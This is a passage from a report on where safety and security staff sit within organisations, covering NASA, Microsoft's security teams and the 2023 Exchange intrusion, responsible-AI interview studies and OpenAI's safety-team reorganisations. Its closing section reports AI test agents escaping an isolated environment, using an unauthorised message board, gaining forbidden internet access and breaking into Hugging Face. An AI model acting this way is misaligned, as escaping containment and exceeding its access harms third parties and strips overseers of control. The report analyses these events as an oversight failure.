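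The landing has moved to Artemis IV, planned for 2028. Smith (2026) reports in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* that in October 2026 the panel praised Isaacman's changes but said it would soon recommend that NASA re-examine that mission too. One concern is that NASA requires the lander to touch down once without a crew and restart its engine, but does not require it to show that it can take off and return to lunar orbit. The panel can only advise, and Isaacman wants astronauts on the Moon before January 2029.

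## Microsoft's central security group, dissolved in 2014

Software is a closer comparison for AI labs than roads or spacecraft. After 2002 Microsoft assigned a central security team to review most of its products before release, and in 2014 it moved that work into a product division. In 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud, and a federal inquiry blamed the company's security culture. The evidence connecting the break-in to the reorganization is weak.

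### The Gates memo and the Security Development Lifecycle

On January 15, 2002, after fast-spreading worms such as Code Red and Nimda, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates sent all full-time staff a memo headed "Trustworthy computing", which The Register published. When employees had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security." According to a slide posted by the computing association USENIX, 7,000 programmers were to stop development that February for security training.

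Microsoft turned this one-off effort into a routine in 2004, when it launched the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security tasks for each stage of developing software. The SDL was compulsory for software that handled personal data, was used in organizations or connected to a network. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how it worked. When a team began planning a product, the central security team assigned it an adviser, called a "security buddy". During design, the product team worked out what an attacker might want, how they could reach it and how to stop them. Programmers then scanned their code for common errors, fed the program malformed data to see whether it would fail, and reviewed the code by hand. Once the product was nearly complete, the team reviewed the code again, including any carried over from earlier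 versions.

Two to six months before the product was finished, the central team carried out a Final Security Review. It re-examined bugs first labelled as security problems but later judged harmless, and for major releases it tried to break into the software. Lipner and Howard write that the review gave top management a picture of how well the software would withstand attack, rather than a simple pass or fail. If the review found a pattern of flaws, the product team was supposed to go back and fix the cause. The review was compulsory, but they do not say that the central team could block a release on its own.

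Microsoft kept the central team small so that product teams would remain responsible for security. But Lipner and Howard called such a team critical to the SDL's success, partly because it ensured that someone outside the product team did the final review. In 1997 the UN had similarly asked for both a general duty on gender and a strong specialist centre.

The early results were encouraging. Microsoft issued 62 security bulletins for Windows 2000, which it had developed without the SDL, and 24 for Windows Server 2003, which went through most of its steps, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*. In two years it issued only one bulletin for the newer system's web server, about a component that was off by default. Lipner and Howard still thought it premature to draw firm conclusions from such small samples. Microsoft also did the counting itself, and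 other changes between the two versions may have helped. Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* reports some outside support, from tests by the security researcher Dan Kaminsky that showed a significant drop in vulnerabilities. All of this evidence concerns software that customers installed themselves, whereas the 2023 failure was in a service that Microsoft ran.

### The 2014 breakup

Budd, who spent ten years in Microsoft's Security Response Center, wrote in GeekWire that the security engineers belonged to the Windows division until about 2008, when Microsoft merged them with a much smaller corporate group called Trustworthy Computing. The SDL's early successes therefore came while its central team was part of a product division.

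In September 2014 Microsoft cut 2,100 jobs, part of a plan to eliminate 18,000, and broke up its Trustworthy Computing group. The group's engineers went to the Cloud and Enterprise division and its policy staff to Legal and Corporate Affairs. A spokesperson would not say how many people the group had employed or how many of them had lost their jobs, according to MacSurfer's *Microsoft reorgs its Trustworthy Computing group; cuts some staff*. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much capacity Microsoft lost.

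Scott Charney, who ran the group, said he had designed the changes himself. In Microsoft's *Looking Forward* (2014), he argued that the company's security processes, built for boxed products released every three years, were inadequate for cloud services that changed constantly. He wrote that central oversight was still necessary but "simply not sufficient". He continued to lead the Trustworthy Computing team from inside Cloud and Enterprise, and the team kept its company-wide responsibility for the SDL and for a similar programme covering the operation of online services.

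Much of this was relocation, like the move of Tarnbrook's safety unit to the vice-president for products. The team kept its head and its main duties, but now belonged to a division whose products it had to assess. Microsoft also split off the privacy work and cut an unknown number of posts. (It later broke up an AI ethics team as well.)

Budd thought the move might improve security. He wrote that power at Microsoft came from revenue, and that the separate group earned none. He remembered getting more done as part of Windows, and the last major changes to Microsoft's patching methods dated from that period. He also told Lemos (*How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy*, 2014) that security staff who join a project at the start avoid the frustration of asking for changes later. Advocates of gender mainstreaming had made a similar case against separate women's bureaux.

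This argument is strongest when the security team wants to change another division's product. It is weaker when the team objects to a release by its own division, because the division's head can use the same power against the team. Budd himself expected the privacy staff to gain influence in another way, by joining the legal department, which earned no revenue but could force changes on Windows and Office because of antitrust concerns.

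### The stolen key

In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The group accessed mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and private experts, investigated and concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion "should never have occurred".

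When someone signs in to their email, Microsoft's identity system issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. The hackers had obtained one of these keys and could make their own tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft changed these keys by hand, and it stopped changing them in 2021 after the process led to a major outage. It had no system to warn staff that an old key was still valid. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw made it work for government and business accounts too.

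The State Department discovered the intrusion in detailed logs that came only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had obtained the key but had confirmed none by the time the Board reported. In September 2023 the company had published a probable explanation, but it soon realized that it had no evidence for a central part. It corrected the statement six months later, after repeated questions from the Board.

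The Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and in need of an overhaul. It based this on the chain of avoidable errors, the failure to notice the theft, the slow correction, and a separate Russian intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024. It also found that other large cloud companies used protections that Microsoft lacked, although it learned of these partly from briefings by Microsoft's competitors. The Board attributed the failures to decisions that gave security spending and risk management too little priority.

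The Board made 25 recommendations. The first was that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a plan for security reforms with specific dates, and hold leaders at every level accountable for it. The Board also wanted the company to consider putting security ahead of new features until it had made substantial improvements. It asked cloud companies to change keys automatically and provide basic security logs at no extra charge.

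### Did the breakup matter?

The Board did not link the intrusion to the 2014 breakup or mention the Trustworthy Computing group in its report. It quoted Gates's memo and concluded that Microsoft "has drifted away from this ethos", but did not say when the drift began.

Some of the failures predate the breakup. Microsoft designed its consumer identity system more than 20 years ago, with keys that staff had to change by hand. Investigators connect Storm-0558 to the 2009 attack on Google and the 2011 attack on the security company RSA. The Board found that the other major cloud companies had since worked to protect their identity systems against this kind of threat. Microsoft had not done enough, although it still had its central group for three years after the RSA attack.

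Other failures came long afterwards. Microsoft stopped changing the keys seven years after the breakup. It also bought a company in 2020 without discovering that hackers had compromised an engineer's laptop, which they used to enter Microsoft's network in 2021. Either a strong central group or a well-run embedded team might have caught these mistakes.

The move to the cloud is another possible explanation, and it was Charney's own reason for reorganizing. The SDL was mainly a way to find flaws before release, whereas an old key becomes more dangerous the longer a service runs. Satya Nadella also became Microsoft's chief executive in 2014 and set out to change the whole company's culture. A simple comparison of the years before and after 2014 could not separate the effect of moving the security team from his influence or that of the wider job cuts.

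The best evidence that security staff were losing arguments with product teams comes from the Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws. Andrew Harris, a Microsoft engineer, told ProPublica that he found a weakness in a sign-in product in 2016 and that the centre dismissed his concerns. Russian hackers later exploited the weakness in the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020. ProPublica's reporter told New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) that the centre was understaffed and in conflict with product teams. A former employee had told her that staff learned to look for reasons to leave a flaw alone, or "won't fix" it.

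Harris now works for a competitor, but Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. The findings fit the theory that the security staff had too little independence after 2014, but they do not establish it, because there are no staffing figures or records of refused fixes from the years before. The case does show that moving security staff closer to engineering was not enough to make engineering managers put security first.

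### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it after the Russian intrusion and again after the Board's report. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted all of the Board's findings at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *A Cascade of Security Failures* (2025). Sixteen of the 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft. Smith said the company was acting on all of them and had added 18 objectives of its own.

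He also said that Microsoft had added 1,600 security engineers that fiscal year and would create another 800 security posts in the next. These figures measure new capacity better than the one Microsoft uses most often, the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers. That number includes work by technical staff across the company and, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), covers 11 months.

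The initiative changed who is accountable for security. Nadella took overall responsibility instead of delegating it. Microsoft tied part of its senior leaders' annual bonuses to security and made security part of every employee's regular review. For years, evaluators had urged aid agencies to adopt similar incentives, but hardly any did. At first, Microsoft's senior leaders reviewed progress every week and updated the directors every quarter, according to Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024). By April 2025, the leaders reviewed it every two weeks, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). That is still frequent, but in the aid agencies, senior leaders' attention was the first thing to fade.

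Microsoft appointed deputy chief information security officers for its engineering divisions. These senior specialists check that engineers consider security when making decisions, and report to the company's chief information security officer, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*. Together they form the Cybersecurity Governance Council. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* quotes Microsoft as saying that the council's members "take responsibility for the company's overall cyber risk, defense, and compliance".

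This hub-and-spoke arrangement differs from the old Trustworthy Computing group, a separate department that sent advisers to product teams and reviewed their finished work. The deputies have continuing responsibility for a division's security and share what they know through the council, so the other divisions should learn about a problem found in one. A deputy who disagrees with a division's managers can also appeal to her own boss.

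But the hub is not fully independent of the products. According to Microsoft's annual filing for 2025, the chief information security officer reports to the executive in charge of cloud and AI. A deputy who wants to delay a cloud release may therefore soon have to appeal to the person who runs the cloud business. NASA's later design avoided part of this problem by funding its technical authorities separately from the projects they judged. Microsoft's safeguard is that senior leaders can lose pay over poor security, which works only if the company is willing to cut a successful executive's bonus.

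### Progress and results

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), the initiative's fourth, lists three objectives that had reached their target, three that were nearly complete and twelve that had made significant progress. The previous report, from November 2025, listed 28 objectives, according to Microsoft's *Operationalizing security*. If that total has not changed, ten objectives fall into none of these three groups.

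Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives figures for particular protections:

- Sign-in methods that resist phishing cover 99.97 percent of combinations of users and devices.
- Microsoft has removed public access from more than 732,000 resources and retired 1.4 million unused apps.
- It has fixed more than 550,000 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software.
- Security engineers confirmed more than 90 percent of the findings of a new AI system that looks for weaknesses in cloud services.
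- More than 99 percent of full-time employees completed a compulsory training course.

Most of these figures are more informative than the aid agencies' counts of projects that mentioned women, because hackers cannot get in through an unused app once it has been removed. But they measure the work Microsoft has done, and a company can close 1.4 million entry points and still miss one that attackers use. The figures also come from Microsoft itself.

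There is little independent evidence of results. Rob Joyce, a member of the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to replace outdated systems and improve basic security, but this describes effort rather than results. Thurrott doubted Microsoft's claim that this was the largest cybersecurity project in history, because the company had not halted development of its main products as it had in 2002.

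An early test of Microsoft's new priorities was discouraging. In May 2024, the same month it promised to put security first, the company announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly takes screenshots. Microsoft changed its plans in June, but only after outside experts objected to the security and privacy risks.

The Board had recommended that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, check every year which protections the major cloud companies were using and publish the results. Such a review would test Microsoft's figures and show whether its competitors were still ahead. The Board itself could not follow up, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

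## AI ethics staff working inside product teams

Microsoft also broke up a team of AI ethics specialists, and in this case there is a recording of the manager explaining the decision to them. The Ethics and Society team helped designers apply Microsoft's responsible AI principles to products. In 2020 it had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganization in October 2022 left it with about seven, and Microsoft closed it in March 2023 during layoffs of 10,000 employees.

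Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, speaking to the team after the October cut. He said the chief executive and chief technology officer were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined and said the team was "evolving". He said more of its energy would go into the product teams, and the central hub was "devolving its abilities and responsibilities". He also said Microsoft would not eliminate the team, but it did so five months later.

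Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules for AI. It said that over six years it had increased the number of people in that office and in product teams who were accountable for its AI principles. But the statement gave no figures and added that "all of us at Microsoft" were accountable too, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the team. Most of the people who left the team in October moved to other jobs at Microsoft and may have taken their skills with them.

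Former members thought Microsoft had lost the link between its rules and its products. According to one, designers would read the central office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team showed them how, and wrote rules where none existed. In 2022 it studied Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. A prompt with just an artist's name and a medium produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without doing so, while Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the team's concerns. The team still existed when it gave this advice, so the dispute is better evidence of how little power it had than of the effects of closing it.

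### Meta's Responsible AI team

Meta set up its Responsible AI team in 2019, according to McKay's *Meta Disbands Responsible AI Team*. In 2023 Meta laid off some members, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, and then split up the rest that November. Most of them joined the division that builds generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure.

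Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team to put more resources into generative AI, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023). A Meta spokesman, Jon Carvill, said the former members would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts" on responsible AI, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*. Only weeks earlier, Meta (2023) had written in a document for the British government's AI Safety Summit that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team", a description of its staffing that was out of date by the end of November.

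Much less is known about what Meta's specialists thought they had lost. They presumably kept their expertise, but they no longer had a leader whose only job was responsible AI.

### The interview studies

Neither case shows how specialists fare once they work among people with other goals. The best evidence on that comes from interviews, mostly at unnamed companies.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and 11 volunteered for it on top of their official jobs. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on the lead author's interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The team also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer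 (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people from eight American workplaces between February and July 2023.

Interviews are a good way to learn how an objection fails, because the reasons seldom appear in a policy or an organization chart, but a poor way to learn how often it fails or whether products became safer. The researchers found many interviewees through personal contacts and referrals, so the samples do not represent the industry. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. This could bias the results in either direction, since people with a grievance may be more willing to talk, but those with the worst stories may be legally barred from speaking. None of the three studies set out to compare embedded specialists with a separate unit doing the same work.

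The interviews also give only the ethics staff's view of product teams. To check the other side, Ali's team wrote to ten product managers its members knew at large technology firms. Only one of the six who answered had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The ethics staff had mostly described product teams as agreeable, so lack of contact may be a bigger problem than hostility.

### Launch dates and performance measures

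Product managers control the time and money that ethics work needs, and their main concern is usually the launch. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed rarely met anyone who opposed their aims, but people who agreed with them still said there was no time. Teams often consulted the ethics staff after training a model, when a serious change would delay the release. Ahlawat and colleagues spoke to an applied scientist whom a company had brought in three months before a major launch with the instructions, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

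When time is short, product teams prefer quick fixes. One company added a list of blocked terms before a public demonstration, and the list broke other systems. The same scientist thought product teams would choose such fixes nine times out of ten if responsible AI staff were not involved.

Performance measures create a similar problem over a longer period. Specialists in product teams told Rakova and colleagues that they had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which customers leave). A harm that never happens does not show up in these figures, and preventing it may make them worse. A doctoral student whom Ali and colleagues call James had interned at a company that depended on user engagement. His job was to find proof that slowing the product down would cost less than the harm it prevented. He never saw evidence strong enough to persuade the company,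 so it continued to favour engagement.

Some specialists respond by changing their vocabulary. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. This works when a safety problem also makes the product worse, as when a chatbot invents facts. It would not have helped the specialist at Tarnbrook, whose model was dangerous because it was good at breaking into hospital computers. A manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that when a measure hurts the product and there is no legal risk, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road".

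### Reorganizations and personal risk

James had three bosses during his three-month internship. He could not find out what earlier staff had learned, so it was hard to avoid repeating their projects. Ali and colleagues found that frequent reorganizations were especially damaging to ethics staff, who had little formal authority and relied on colleagues they had slowly won over. After each reorganization, they had to win over new people.

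According to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025), Meta reorganized its AI teams in May 2025 to speed up product development, and had done so for a similar reason in 2023. An internal memo said the new structure would give each group more ownership and minimize its dependence on others. That is a sensible way to work faster, but needing another group's safety approval is the kind of dependence such a plan tries to reduce.

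An ethics specialist who objects without a formal procedure for doing so takes a personal risk. One of Ali's interviewees, called Dave in the study, had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to be the one to find a problem close to a launch, and he saw no protection for himself if he had to become a whistleblower. Other interviewees said the pressure was worse for people from marginalized backgrounds, who often felt a stronger duty to speak up. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports a similar pattern among AI practitioners, several of whom described "ethical fatigue" from caring about goals their employers undervalued. Women and members of racial minorities reported more strain when colleagues expected them to speak for everyone not represented on the team.

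Seniority gives staff some protection against being ignored. Several people told Rakova and colleagues that managers listened to their concerns because they were senior. A data scientist who volunteered for responsible AI work had seen ethical problems but could not get managers and the responsible AI team to discuss them properly. UNDP's junior gender focal points were in much the same position.

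### What embedded staff know

Even so, few of these interviewees wanted to work in isolation from products. When Rakova and colleagues asked about an ideal future, they described responsible AI as part of every stage of product development. The arrangements they said already helped included embedded roles, shared accountability, review boards and a way to escalate problems to management. When the researchers presented their early findings at a workshop, several groups recommended that people at many levels, from employees to board members, be able to veto an AI system.

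The main advantage of embedding ethics staff is that they get better information. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics teams inside product or engineering departments knew more about what was coming and could concentrate on the riskiest projects. Staff without good access waste a lot of effort. One had to write software to collect data from a product because its owners would not provide a suitable connection for testing. But being in the right department was not always enough. A manager in one product organization said that teams sometimes kept their release dates secret.

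Early involvement can also change what a company decides to build. In *Making the Right Thing* (2025), practitioners compared several ideas for AI products and considered ethics alongside commercial goals. Ethical risks often dominated the discussion, and the practitioners rejected some ideas mainly because of them. This result supports early involvement, but it does not show that embedded staff can stop a release, because an idea is much easier to reject than a finished product with a launch date.

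These benefits depend on having a specialist in the team. Engineers who receive a toolkit instead may misuse it even if they know the product well. In one study of software for measuring fairness, many practitioners ran every available test without understanding the differences, then picked results to argue that their model was fair. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) cites this among many examples of poor training. Some engineers do not think the subject concerns them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an effort to improve a technology organization's checklists, templates and audits. After sitting in on meetings and talking to staff, the researchers concluded that the more urgent problem was that project teams felt disconnected from the process and resisted it. They studied only one organization, but the aid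 agencies had a similar problem with manuals that staff did not read.

### More formal since 2023

Conditions have improved since the first interviews. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. In the early studies, responsible AI work usually depended on individual enthusiasts. Studies since 2023 more often describe dedicated jobs, routine fairness tests and internal audits, and in some companies good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Because the same people were interviewed both times, this is stronger evidence of change than a comparison of two different samples.

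More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development, and recent interviewees still describe large gaps in staffing. The review is limited by its sources, since 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning rather than generative AI, and the reviewers call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Conditions may be different at those labs, where safety staff are often closer to the core research than a fairness specialist at a social media company, but the pressure to release models quickly is at least as strong.

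Accountability is also unclear in many companies. Professionals often do not know which roles have the power to make decisions, according to *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025). *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* reports that local teams interpret the same central principles differently depending on their field, region and stage of work. In *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), 25 AI practitioners at one large company mostly followed their own teams' practices day to day and dealt with company-wide rules mainly at product launches and compliance reviews.

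A compulsory review before launch is one of the more promising ways to support embedded staff. Some companies studied by Ahlawat and colleagues had added an ethics review to the privacy and security checks that every product must pass. The reviews were voluntary at first, and one specialist remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. Once senior leaders made them compulsory, product teams had to think about possible harms in advance. Leaders also read the review documents closely enough to ask whether a team had cherry-picked its data. Deng and colleagues likewise conclude that ethics work lasts longer when companies build it into launch decisions and other routine steps.

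But the scientist whose findings would not matter worked at a company that already had such a review procedure. Specialists can raise concerns in a review, but the product team may still make the final decision. One of Ahlawat's interviewees thought it was best to involve the legal department, because a single lawyer who said that regulation required a change could overrule any number of executives who objected. However, some specialists said that their teams now spent so much time on legal compliance that they had little left for problems the law did not cover.

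## OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI closed three specialist teams and put its safety staff under its research department. It also either broke up or rearranged a fourth team, Preparedness, which tests whether models could cause a catastrophe. No evaluator has studied these changes the way evaluators studied UNDP or the World Bank. Outsiders know about them mainly from journalists' sources, company statements and former staff, and these accounts often conflict.

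### Superalignment and the missing computing power

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and pledged it 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured. Senior leadership, a single mission and a large computing budget made the team a strong specialist unit on paper.

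OpenAI apparently never gave the team the computing power it had promised. In May 2024 Fortune's Jeremy Kahn, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that management had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and that its share never came close to 20 percent. Outsiders could not check the pledge because they did not know how much computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 or how the company meant to spread a fifth of it over four years. UNDP's promise of 10 percent for gender had a similar weakness.

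Sutskever and Leike resigned that same month. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike complained that the company's safety culture had lost out to new products. He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into broader research efforts, according to Fortune (2024). Within days, the company set up a Safety and Security Committee on its board and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards.

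More researchers left over the summer. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term dangers of very capable AI had gone. Those who left included John Schulman, one of the company's founders. Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI, and his figure depends on whom he counted, but the names of those who left are on the public record.

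If Kahn's sources are right, the team was already failing to get enough computing power when it was a separate unit with well-known leaders, though dissolving it may have made matters worse. The women's bureaux in aid agencies were also separate and underfunded.

### AGI Readiness

The AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, worked on policy and considered how OpenAI and society should prepare for artificial general intelligence (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

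Brundage announced his resignation on October 23, 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. In a farewell post, he wrote that the team's economists would move under the company's new chief economist and the rest would join other teams. He thought neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. The Obsolete Newsletter presented the closure as part of OpenAI's shift away from its original focus on safety.

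Brundage also said he wanted more freedom to publish, since he could not publish everything he wanted to while at OpenAI. His team had been well placed to judge whether OpenAI was prepared, and OpenAI lost that internal assessor when it closed the team. After leaving, Brundage could speak independently but no longer had inside access.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which The Verge covered in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. He said that other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness used to do, and that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI. He listed the safety systems, preparedness, alignment and model policy teams, as well as others that handle investigations.

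The figure is useful because it comes from sworn testimony and Kolter said which teams he meant. But it includes the people who write OpenAI's rules for model behavior, so it cannot be compared with Kokotajlo's narrower count from 2024. OpenAI has published no equivalent figure for the period after its July 2026 reorganizations.

### Mission Alignment was not alignment research

In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams. This did not end OpenAI's alignment research, though many accounts have since said it did, perhaps because of the team's name.

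The team had the nontechnical purpose of promoting OpenAI's stated mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead the team. When the team closed, Achiam became chief futurist.

Confusion about OpenAI's mission alignment team began early. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, described the team's purpose as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which fairly describes alignment research. Gizmodo later called the team the apparent successor to Superalignment. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* lists it among the predecessors of Preparedness, although Preparedness is older.

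OpenAI kept its alignment team when it closed Mission Alignment, and five months later it promoted its head of alignment, Mia Glaese. The closure is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI distributed its technical safety work. But it did remove a small group whose job was to keep attention on the mission, and the role that replaced the group was short-lived, since Achiam resigned in July.

### Safety moves under research, July 2026

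On July 10, 2026, WIRED reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving after a reorganization meant to integrate the safety and research teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

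This was mostly a relocation, like the one at Tarnbrook described earlier. The specialists kept their jobs but got a new chain of command. aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* points out that this chain runs from Jain to Glaese to Chen. Chen leads the research that produces the models. If Jain objects to a model that Chen wants finished, the people above her have their own reasons to go ahead.

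The change may have been smaller than it looked. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that it was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead. Glaese also came from alignment research, so she is presumably more receptive to safety objections than a product executive would be. But the arrangement depends on her staying in the post.

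In his memo, Chen explained the merger by saying that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told WIRED that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Scott Charney made much the same argument in 2014, when he moved Microsoft's security team closer to its cloud engineers. Faster releases are a good reason to involve safety staff earlier, but also a reason to worry when those staff report to the managers who set the pace.

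In July, it was fair for Gizmodo to suggest the generous reading that a young industry is still learning where safety checks belong, and to note that there was no direct evidence OpenAI was cutting them to speed up its releases.

Even so, OpenAI lost a lot of experience in a short time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of Heidecke, Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. It also cites a WIRED report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were in a messy reorganization. Such upheaval can separate safety staff from the colleagues they have won over, as happened to the AI ethics specialists in the interview studies.

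### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in late 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. The team works from the company's Preparedness Framework, which at first covered cybersecurity, persuasion, models acting on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team's leadership changed often, as Obsolete reported in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The first head, Aleksander Mądry, moved to another job in 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run the team.

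In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams. The company reportedly called this "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public. On August 18 an OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety".

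Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologized for the outlet's earlier story and wrote that, as it understood, the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) but kept the article because it considered the arrangement undisputed. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

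The two sides agree on most of the facts. Scandinaro has stepped down as head of Preparedness and now studies the effects of self-improving AI. Each risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, now has its own senior person responsible for it. The work continues, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether those people still form a team.

OpenAI named no successor to Scandinaro in its statement, and the research leaders report to someone who also oversees other safety work. By the company's own account, Preparedness has apparently lost its separate head, one of the marks of a specialist unit. It may still have a common budget, regular meetings and dedicated staff, in which case "disbanded" is too strong.

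Someone also has to put the separate results together, a role nobody had in NASA's shuttle programme. Suppose a model is fairly good at both hacking and improving its successor. The cyber leader and the self-improvement leader might each find the risk tolerable, even though the combination could be much more dangerous. Jain is the obvious person to notice this, if she has time.

### The warning in May

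In July 2026, without OpenAI's knowledge, AI agents it was testing escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. After a security alert on July 19, OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents, and it took public responsibility on July 21.

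The failure had begun much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents getting forbidden access to the internet. When agents' activity brought down an internal service in early July, the leaders who handled the problem either did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance. Staff responded much as NASA had responded to foam damage. They fixed the security holes they had found, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

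OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to early signals. It has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or allow it to restart. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If staff follow them, these rules will give a junior researcher a clear procedure for making other people act, which UNDP's gender focal points never had.

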